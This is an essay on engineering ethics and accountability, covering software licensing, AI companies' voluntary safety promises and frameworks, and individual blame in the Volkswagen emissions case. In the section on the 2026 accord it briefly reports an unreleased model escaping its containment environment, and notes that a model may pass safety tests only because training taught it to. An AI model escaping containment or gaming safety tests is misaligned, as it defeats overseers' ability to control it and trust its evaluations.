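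A code that lists both values can't decide between them, and the ACM acknowledges that its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Gogoll and colleagues expect engineers to pick whichever value justifies the cheapest option, or to go with their gut feeling. Engineers may also leave ethics until the product is finished, when it is hard to change.

This argument holds for difficult trade-offs, but many scandals don't involve one. Any code that requires honesty forbids the false promise in Kogan's survey, with no need to balance values. A vague code can still rule out the worst conduct if someone enforces it.

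For harder cases, Gogoll and colleagues propose that development teams deliberate about ethics as they work. The team first identifies the values at stake for the company, for society and for its own members. It then questions those values by asking whether it would want every similar product to have this feature, whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and what attitudes the feature will encourage. Finally, the team looks for a technically possible design. The care robot's camera could help its owner live independently but could also film them undressed, so the team might stop it from recording some scenes and let only doctors see the rest.

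Putting an ethicist on every team would be expensive, and there may not be enough ethicists who understand software. Gogoll and colleagues would therefore train engineers to deliberate about ethics themselves. This is plausible, but they don't report testing whether teams that deliberate build less harmful products. A team with a deadline can also convince itself that the choice it already wanted to make is right.

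The method covers only choices that developers control, which don't include whether to build a robot or how to make money from it. Engineers who notice that managers have overlooked a serious problem have a duty to raise it, but they don't get to decide. At a company with a surveillance business model, the team could discuss how to store personal data safely, but the decision to make money from that data would be outside its remit.

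### The dispute over licensing software engineers

A licence would give engineers who break their profession's rules something to lose. In the 1990s the ACM worked with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, to establish software engineering as a profession. Then the Texas board that licenses engineers asked for help with an exam for software engineers. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing "at this time", and in June 2000 the ACM left the two bodies' joint committee, which it thought had become too focused on licensing.

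The ACM explained its objections to licensing software engineers in Communications of the ACM. They could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, a general American qualification whose exams covered topics such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. The council also worried that a licence would assure the public that its holder could produce reliable software, when nobody knew enough about software to give that assurance.

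John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing, raised more objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies, so almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software would not have needed a licence. The exam had to be multiple choice, because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking, and updating it typically took three years. It was also unclear who would need a licence, since testers, project managers and people who build spreadsheets can all affect what software does.

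Several of these are objections to the American system of the time. A legislature could end the exemption for company employees and commission a better exam. Deciding who needs a licence is harder, but Knight and Leveson note that in construction only the engineer who authorises a design has to be licensed, however many people worked on it. A law could similarly require a licensed engineer to approve a risky AI test. But, as Mittelstadt notes, there may be no single person who fully understands a large AI system, and a signature from someone who doesn't understand it offers little protection.

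The United States eventually got a specialised exam. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board and the IEEE Computer Society among its developers. The exam was first offered in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and NCEES, the council that ran it, decided to end it after April 2019. Demand had been low in Texas long before that. Computer scientists at Rice University wrote in Communications of the ACM that not one student had asked them about licensing in four years.

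These numbers show that few engineers wanted a licence when they could work without one. They are little help in predicting what would happen if the law required a licence, because engineers would then have to take the exam to keep their jobs.

Licensing could also expose software developers to malpractice suits, which allege a failure to meet the standards of one's profession. According to *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM, courts have consistently declined to treat developers as professionals in the legal sense, so their clients can't bring such suits. Knight and Leveson feared that licences would remove this protection. Engineers might then need costly insurance, and juries and insurers, rather than engineers, might end up defining good practice.

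Supporters favor stronger professional norms partly because legal liability would let courts enforce the profession's standards. But those standards have to be clear enough for a court to apply. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) finds little agreement about what duties people who build AI owe to the public. Until there is more agreement, juries will struggle to tell a careless engineer from a reasonable one who made a different choice.

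AI has revived the case for licensing. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024) quotes her proposal that engineers develop technical standards for each field and police themselves. A witness cited the proposal at a Senate hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

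Others would license a smaller group. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants licences for people whose work on AI directly affects public safety. Mittelstadt would start with developers of high-risk systems and of systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that doctors need a licence while the people who build systems to replace their judgement don't.

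A narrow licence avoids testing everyone who uses a spreadsheet, but it still needs an agreed body of knowledge to test. A profession could also use its licence to keep out competitors, a risk that Stigler described.

The best argument for a licence is that it could help an engineer refuse an order. A manager couldn't hand the work to an unlicensed colleague, and a licensed one would face the same penalty for doing it. But a licence helps engineers refuse only conduct the profession has agreed to forbid. If its standards allowed the collection of data about users' friends, a licensed engineer could have built Facebook's developer tools without breaking its rules. Mittelstadt therefore wants ethical standards for AI companies and their business models, as well as for their employees.

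## What companies' voluntary promises have achieved

Companies can set ethical standards for decisions that engineers don't control, such as which products to build and whom to sell them to. These policies often resemble professional codes, but a company writes its own policy, decides what it means and can drop it, whereas no single employer can repeal a professional norm. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise. After that, an engineer could no longer have cited it to avoid a weapons project, though the ACM's code had not changed.

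A company's policy has one advantage over the ACM's code, because the company can promote or dismiss people according to whether they follow the policy, and the ACM can't do that.

### The charge of ethics washing

Many critics suspect technology companies of ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) sets out their reasons. The companies' principles are abstract and nobody enforces them. Their ethics programmes serve the same commercial goals as the rest of the business, and focus on engineers' design choices rather than on how the company makes money.

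In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) drew on interviews and industry events to study how companies used data ethics between 2014 and 2019. They found that the bigger firms saw it as a kind of insurance against public alarm. They also report that Thomas Metzinger, a member of an expert group advising the European Commission on AI, told the European Parliament that the group had spent months working out "non-negotiable red lines" for AI. He said its industry members then insisted that neither "non-negotiable" nor "red lines" appear in the document. This is one participant's account, and the industry's victory was limited, since the AI Act later banned several uses of AI.

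The charge is hard to prove against a particular company because it concerns motives. People can also be sincere and still give false reassurance. Taylor and Dencik note that staff at Cambridge Analytica and at Kogan's company each claimed they had taken care over research ethics and privacy in their own part of the project.

Defenders of voluntary promises reasonably reply that even an insincere promise gives other people something to use later. Employees can quote it to their managers. Courts and regulators can treat a broken promise as deception, as the FTC did to obtain its 2012 order against Facebook. Legislators can make a promise compulsory, as California did when it required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

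Voluntary promises are easiest to enforce when they are specific, but companies' lawyers know this, and a cautious legal department will try to remove specific commitments. Anyone can tell in July whether a company kept a promise to encrypt all messages by June, while a statement that the company values privacy commits it to almost nothing.

### The people who do ethics work inside companies

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at many Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* summarises the beliefs that hindered these people's work. One was meritocracy, which encourages companies to treat ethics as a matter of individual choice and so excuses the institution. Another was the belief that technology can solve every problem, which makes an ethical problem look like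 a product defect. Moss replies that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that "work exactly as intended". Facebook's developer tools were working as intended when they gave Kogan the data of people's friends, so an engineer looking for bugs would have found nothing to fix.

The third belief was that markets should decide which ideas are good. Ethics owners therefore had to make their case in commercial terms and often ended up with practices that didn't affect profit. They found it easier to argue for limiting a product's possible harm than for changes that would benefit users.

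In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the companies organised their work around launching products, and were likely to put a launch ahead of an ethics review that threatened to delay it. Companies also rewarded measurable results, while an ethics worker's best result might be preventing a harm, which is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade people.

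Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling". Staff may ignore a company's policy in their daily work, or follow it without achieving its purpose. Either way, improvement depends on individuals willing to take the personal risk of raising problems. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, although fairness to them is one of the field's main aims.

These interviews are better evidence of how ethics work fails than of how often it fails. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the worst stories may have stayed secret. Neither project compared the products of companies with and without ethics teams. An ethics team might prevent a good deal of harm even if its members find the job miserable.

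### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators' institute

Two older industries give a better idea of when self-regulation works. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 by launching Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join. They promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

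Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions, since a company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change very little. The industry association did not yet require outside inspections, and it did not expel members for breaking the codes.

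The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it had cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. They also found that members' toxic air pollution had risen compared with that of similar non-member plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

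After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It grades the plants, and the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

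Unplanned automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, while the plants' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible to 88%. Most people who have studied INPO count it as a success, including Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors have also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO's inspectors nor the government's had caught.

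INPO had inspections and a way to embarrass executives in front of their peers, both of which Responsible Care lacked. It also had a regulator, the NRC, behind it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the owner's recovery plan, and the company's top executives soon left.

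The title of Rees's book refers to the industry's shared fate. Nuclear operators believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could close all their plants, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. They also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were local monopolies. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to the utility in the next state.

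### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, help people identify AI-generated content and protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of the 16 scored zero.

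A zero here means the company published nothing that counted toward the score. Some companies with zeros may have had good security that they preferred not to describe to potential thieves. Apple signed a year after the first companies, which may explain part of its low score. A high score doesn't show that the promise caused the conduct, because companies tend to promise what they already do or plan to do.

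Two years after companies made these promises, outsiders still couldn't tell how far many of them had been kept. Much of this uncertainty comes from the promises themselves, which were often too vague to show what a company had to do. There was also no system for monitoring the companies or informing the public.

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a successor to the 2023 promises with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. This is better than the 2023 version because someone outside the company will assess the controls. But Duball,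 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expected the companies to police one another.

The accord's reliance on outside auditors soon looked fragile. Two days after signing it, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that the firings show why self-policing fails, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but auditors learn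 much less from a company whose employees are afraid to talk.

Auditors also need something definite to check. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run reactor looked like, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's good results on a safety test may mean only that its training taught the model to pass it.

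### Safety frameworks and withdrawn promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In a framework, a company usually names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says what protections it will add if tests suggest that a model has that ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and many of the measures in them are voluntary.

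Frameworks have changed some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed its framework's threshold for help with weapons.

AI companies' frontier safety frameworks are weaker as a way to hold a company to its word. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low. The researchers allow that this may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the commitments so vague that a reader often couldn't predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had followed through.

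Companies have also weakened or abandoned some of their clearest promises:

- In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received anything like that share.
- In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
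- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

A company may have good reason to change its framework, since the first ones were partly guesswork. Anthropic's argument is also somewhat persuasive, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would hurt the company's business, and these companies revised their promises as that situation came closer. If competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, the obvious solution is for all of them to make the same promise.

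### Whether rivals can bind themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

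OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads N words (strictly, fragments of words) and gives the one that actually comes next a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on. Its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a number below which developers agreed not to go.

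Anthropic answered four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own record of loss, but objected to using loss as a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, which teaches a model tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. It can make a model far more capable without affecting the loss, because developers measure loss before that stage begins.

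In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. Developers who couldn't improve the first stage of training would presumably spend the money on the second. Still, an extra year could be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

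The lack of institutions is a bigger problem than the choice of measure. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, a problem the Free Press Journal raised in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* when Altman discussed the idea with employees.

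However, the companies have also acted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Both companies also slowed some of their training after the summer's incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". These slowdowns were temporary, and both companies were already in trouble, so they are little evidence of what either would give up in a year without such incidents.

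A disaster at one AI company would probably bring tougher rules for all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. But unlike nuclear utilities, AI companies compete for the same customers, and one that secretly exceeded an agreed limit could gain a great deal before anyone noticed. They would therefore need stronger inspections and penalties than the utilities had under INPO.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law requires most brokerage firms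 to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

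## When an individual engineer is responsible for harm

Software engineers have no professional body that can bar them from working, the way FINRA can bar stockbrokers. They can still deserve blame, and a few have gone to prison for what they built. Vardi asks whether it is ethical to work for a large technology company, and the answer depends partly on how responsible one employee is for the company's conduct.

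### The usual conditions for blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to know that it might happen, and been free to act differently. Someone who writes a virus alone and releases it on purpose clearly meets all three, but each is harder to establish for an engineer on a large software project.

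Causes are hard to separate when many people make small mistakes. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The software contained errors, but the machine had also been tested too little, its interface was confusing, and nobody properly followed up the first accident reports. Any of these failures might have been harmless without the others. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

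An engineer may write a component without knowing which products will contain it, but this ignorance is an excuse only if it is reasonable. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that executives can be at fault for a subordinate's mistake even if they didn't foresee that exact mistake. It is enough that they should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because they had given staff strong incentives to finish quickly.

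What an engineer ought to know also changes as the field gains experience. One early programmer released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, and it spread across the internet much faster than he expected. Not foreseeing this may have been a reasonable excuse when hardly anyone had seen a worm, but it wouldn't be one now.

Engineers are seldom literally forced to act. When people in organisations say they had no choice, Thompson thinks they usually mean that they disliked all their options. Aristotle gives the example of a ship's captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and so does an engineer who would lose their job for refusing an order. The threat of dismissal may reduce the engineer's blame, especially if their right to stay in the country depends on the job. Causation only determines whether a person can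 be responsible at all, while knowledge and freedom also affect how responsible they are.

### Many hands, and three other barriers

Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, which were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame the organisation as a whole. The person in charge may have been unable to prevent the harm, and blaming everyone equally treats the official who objected the same as the one who gave the order. It is better to ask what each person caused, knew and could have done.

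In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to software and added three more barriers to holding people accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated all four barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands has grown because developers now reuse trained models as well as code. A company selling hiring software might start with a language model that another firm trained, then adjust it with data from a third firm. Different people define the task, pick the data, choose among the trained versions and monitor the result. If the software rejects applicants unfairly, the cause could be at any of these stages. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can learn to trace such harms, and they recommend auditing each stage instead of only the finished product.

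Nissenbaum's next barrier was the "bug". If everyone accepts that software contains errors, nobody has to answer for a particular one. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a well-made model is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, as its developers promised. It will misjudge about 60 of every 1,000 patients, and the developers can say it is working as expected. But they decided 94% was good enough to release, and they can be asked to defend that decision.

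People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A newer version of this excuse is to blame chance. Training a tumour-detection model on the same examples in a different order can change its performance by a surprising amount, so a developer can blame a missed tumour on randomness, despite having chosen how to train and test the model.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products cause. Some now also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

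These barriers often make it hard to discover who is to blame, but someone may still be to blame. In the Volkswagen case, investigators overcame most of these barriers.

### Who did what at Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Several supervisors realised that the engine couldn't meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, which can damage the lungs, and still attract enough buyers. The company admitted what happened next in a 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, which refers to the supervisors only by letter.

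Engineers working for these supervisors wrote software to cheat the emissions test, borrowing the idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of driving. The software ran the emissions controls properly when it detected this pattern but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit.

Some engineers objected early. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was only a way to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American cars. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their immediate supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development. At a meeting in November, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. His successor let the project continue after another angry meeting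 in October 2007.

By 2012 some of the cars were breaking down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then improved the software by making it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody does that during a test on rollers. Some of them again raised concerns and asked their superiors for a decision. A supervisor approved the change in April 2013.

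Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014. Volkswagen employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until one of them disobeyed instructions in August 2015 and revealed that the cars behaved differently during tests.

American courts punished two employees in 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017) covers James Liang, who admitted helping to design the software. Davies (2017), in *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*, covers Oliver Schmidt, a manager who oversaw emissions issues in the United States. In May 2025, after a trial lasting almost four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four more people of fraud. These are the sentences, using the German figures in dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025):

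| Person | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 3 years 4 months, $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager for US emissions issues | 7 years, $400,000 fine |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007–2011 | 4 years 6 months |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months |
| Thorsten D. | Department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Board member for development, VW brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

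The German court estimated the damage at €2.1 billion but didn't hold all four equally responsible. Claims Journal (2025) reports the judge's reasons. Hadler received the longest sentence because his superiors listened to him and he could have stopped the fraud. Jelden had taken part in the crucial decision in 2006. Thorsten D. had cooperated early and was the first to admit the cheating to American authorities.

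Neusser was the most senior of the four, but the judge found that he had learned of the cheating only in 2013. The American plea agreement implies an earlier date, because the supervisors to whom the software was explained in July 2012 included the head of engine development, which was Neusser's job at the time. But the company made that admission, and no American court has tried Neusser.

According to idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026), appeals against the German verdicts are still pending, and the last major trial opened on 24 November with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Prosecutors accuse the defendants in that trial of, among other things, knowing about the software and failing to stop the company from making and selling the cars.

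### Whether punishing the engineers was just

Liang's lawyer said that he had followed orders to keep his job and support his family, and "wasn't the mastermind". Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge, Sean Cox, sentenced him to 40 months and fined him $200,000. Whether or not the sentence was too harsh, Liang met all the conditions for blame. He helped write the software, he knew what it was for, and he could have refused, though he might have lost his job.

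The better complaint is that other people escaped punishment. When Cox sentenced Schmidt, he noted that "senior management has not been held accountable", according to Ratchet+Wrench (2017). This is partly because Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU, so American courts could punish only the people they could reach.

The defendants in Braunschweig called themselves scapegoats. heise online's *Emissions fraud* reports that the engineers said managers had imposed the cheating over their objections, while management said it had told them to solve the "problems" and had never insisted on breaking the law. An executive who demands a result after hearing that it can't be achieved legally has good reason to expect cheating. But the two sides dispute what the executives heard. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, denies wrongdoing, and poor health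 interrupted his trial soon after it started in 2024.

The presiding judge partly agreed with the defendants. He said that others had played key roles, that some of them had never been charged, and that his chamber would probably not have dropped some of the other cases.

Civil settlements were also lenient toward senior executives. In 2021 Volkswagen agreed that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, would pay €4.1 million. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) puts the damage attributed to him at around €300 million, so he would have paid about 1.4% of it. A court in Celle has since overturned the settlement, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

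Liang's sentence isn't undeserved just because somebody else avoided one, but selective punishment is still unfair, and it can leave a company's leaders free to create the same pressure again. The German sentences look fairer than the American ones in this respect because they depended mainly on what each man knew, when he knew it and whether he could have stopped the fraud. The harshest went to a head of development rather than a junior engineer.

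### Whether it deterred anyone

Cox hoped that Liang's punishment would deter other engineers and executives in the car industry, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*. No one seems to have measured well whether it did. Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, pleaded guilty in 2025 to an American emissions fraud that began in 2010 and continued until 2019, more than a year after both sentences. Hino is only one company, though, and it may have been reluctant to stop because stopping could have exposed what it had already done.

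Punishing individual engineers may do little to deter others. Volkswagen sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about seven years before outside researchers caught it, and the German verdicts came almost a decade after that. An engineer who refuses an order may lose a job next week, while prison is a remote possibility for one who obeys. Punishment also can't deter people who don't think of it. In an experiment McNamara and colleagues published the year after Volkswagen engineer James Liang was sentenced, almost none of the professional developers mentioned Volkswagen.

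Longer prison sentences would do little to prevent these harms. Catching cheats sooner would probably do more, and so would giving engineers a safe way to report them.

### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Engineers in large companies are often replaceable, so an engineer who says that someone else would have done the work is often right. Thompson objects that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everybody. If ten engineers could each write the cheating software, each could point to the other nine, and nobody would be responsible for software that somebody deliberately wrote. Thompson would therefore count an act as a cause of harm if, with nobody else ready to do the same thing, the harm would not have happened without it.

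That answers the question of blame, but an engineer deciding whether to refuse may also want to know whether refusing would help. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that the excuse in its title sometimes succeeds if only results matter, but thought people use it too readily because they overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

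Glover also considered people who say their own share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. On the next, each takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still lose all their lunch. Glover concluded that even a tiny share of a harm should count in proportion to its size. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who writes one small part of a harmful system.

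Refusal can also help by causing a delay. Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 of the cars in the United States over about seven years, or roughly 7,000 a month. If refusals had delayed the launch by three months, and the researchers had still caught the company in 2014, Volkswagen would have sold about 21,000 fewer. The benefit would have been smaller if the fraud had started later but lasted just as long.

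A refusal can raise costs too. Suppose that a system would harm 60,000 people, and that the company will build it only if it expects a profit. The engineer doesn't know the expected profit, but thinks that any figure from zero to $2 million is equally likely. If refusing would cost the company $50,000 in recruitment and lost time, the chance that this makes the project unprofitable is

$50,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 2.5%.

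The engineer's refusal would have a 2.5% chance of protecting all 60,000 people and would otherwise change nothing, so on average it would spare 1,500. If ten engineers refused and each added the same cost, the chance would rise to 25%.

The calculation can also favour staying. An engineer who could make the system 5% less harmful by working on it would spare 3,000 people, twice as many as by refusing. This is a respectable reason to take the job, provided the engineer does reduce the harm. The Volkswagen engineers who stayed raised objections, but they also made the software better at detecting emissions tests.

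These numbers don't matter to someone who thinks taking part is wrong in itself. Glover's example of this view comes from the Soviet dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. An engineer with this view would refuse the work even if someone else were ready to do it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the system's reputation and its maker.

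One of the Therac-25's operators had got used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patients' safety. She therefore missed the one that mattered. Whoever designed the messages had made this mistake likely, so calling it carelessness would be too simple.

Self-driving cars have produced harder cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The driver was at fault, but Uber had also relied on one person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Cooper and colleagues see a similar pattern in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, where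 the company can blame the driver for misusing a feature whose limits it didn't make clear.

An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's idea overlooks the many errors that people supervising automated systems correct before any damage is done. Others then credit the system with being reliable, which makes the eventual failure look even more like the supervisor's fault.

The engineers convicted over Volkswagen's software don't fit Elish's description, even if they were scapegoats for their superiors. They built or protected a system that did exactly what they intended. An engineer who has to approve an AI's code faster than anyone could read it fits much better, because that engineer has a formal duty to catch mistakes but no realistic chance of doing so.

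### Duties assigned in advance

Blame for past actions and a duty to act from now on can fall on different people. A newly hired safety manager isn't to blame for an old defect, but may have a duty to fix it.

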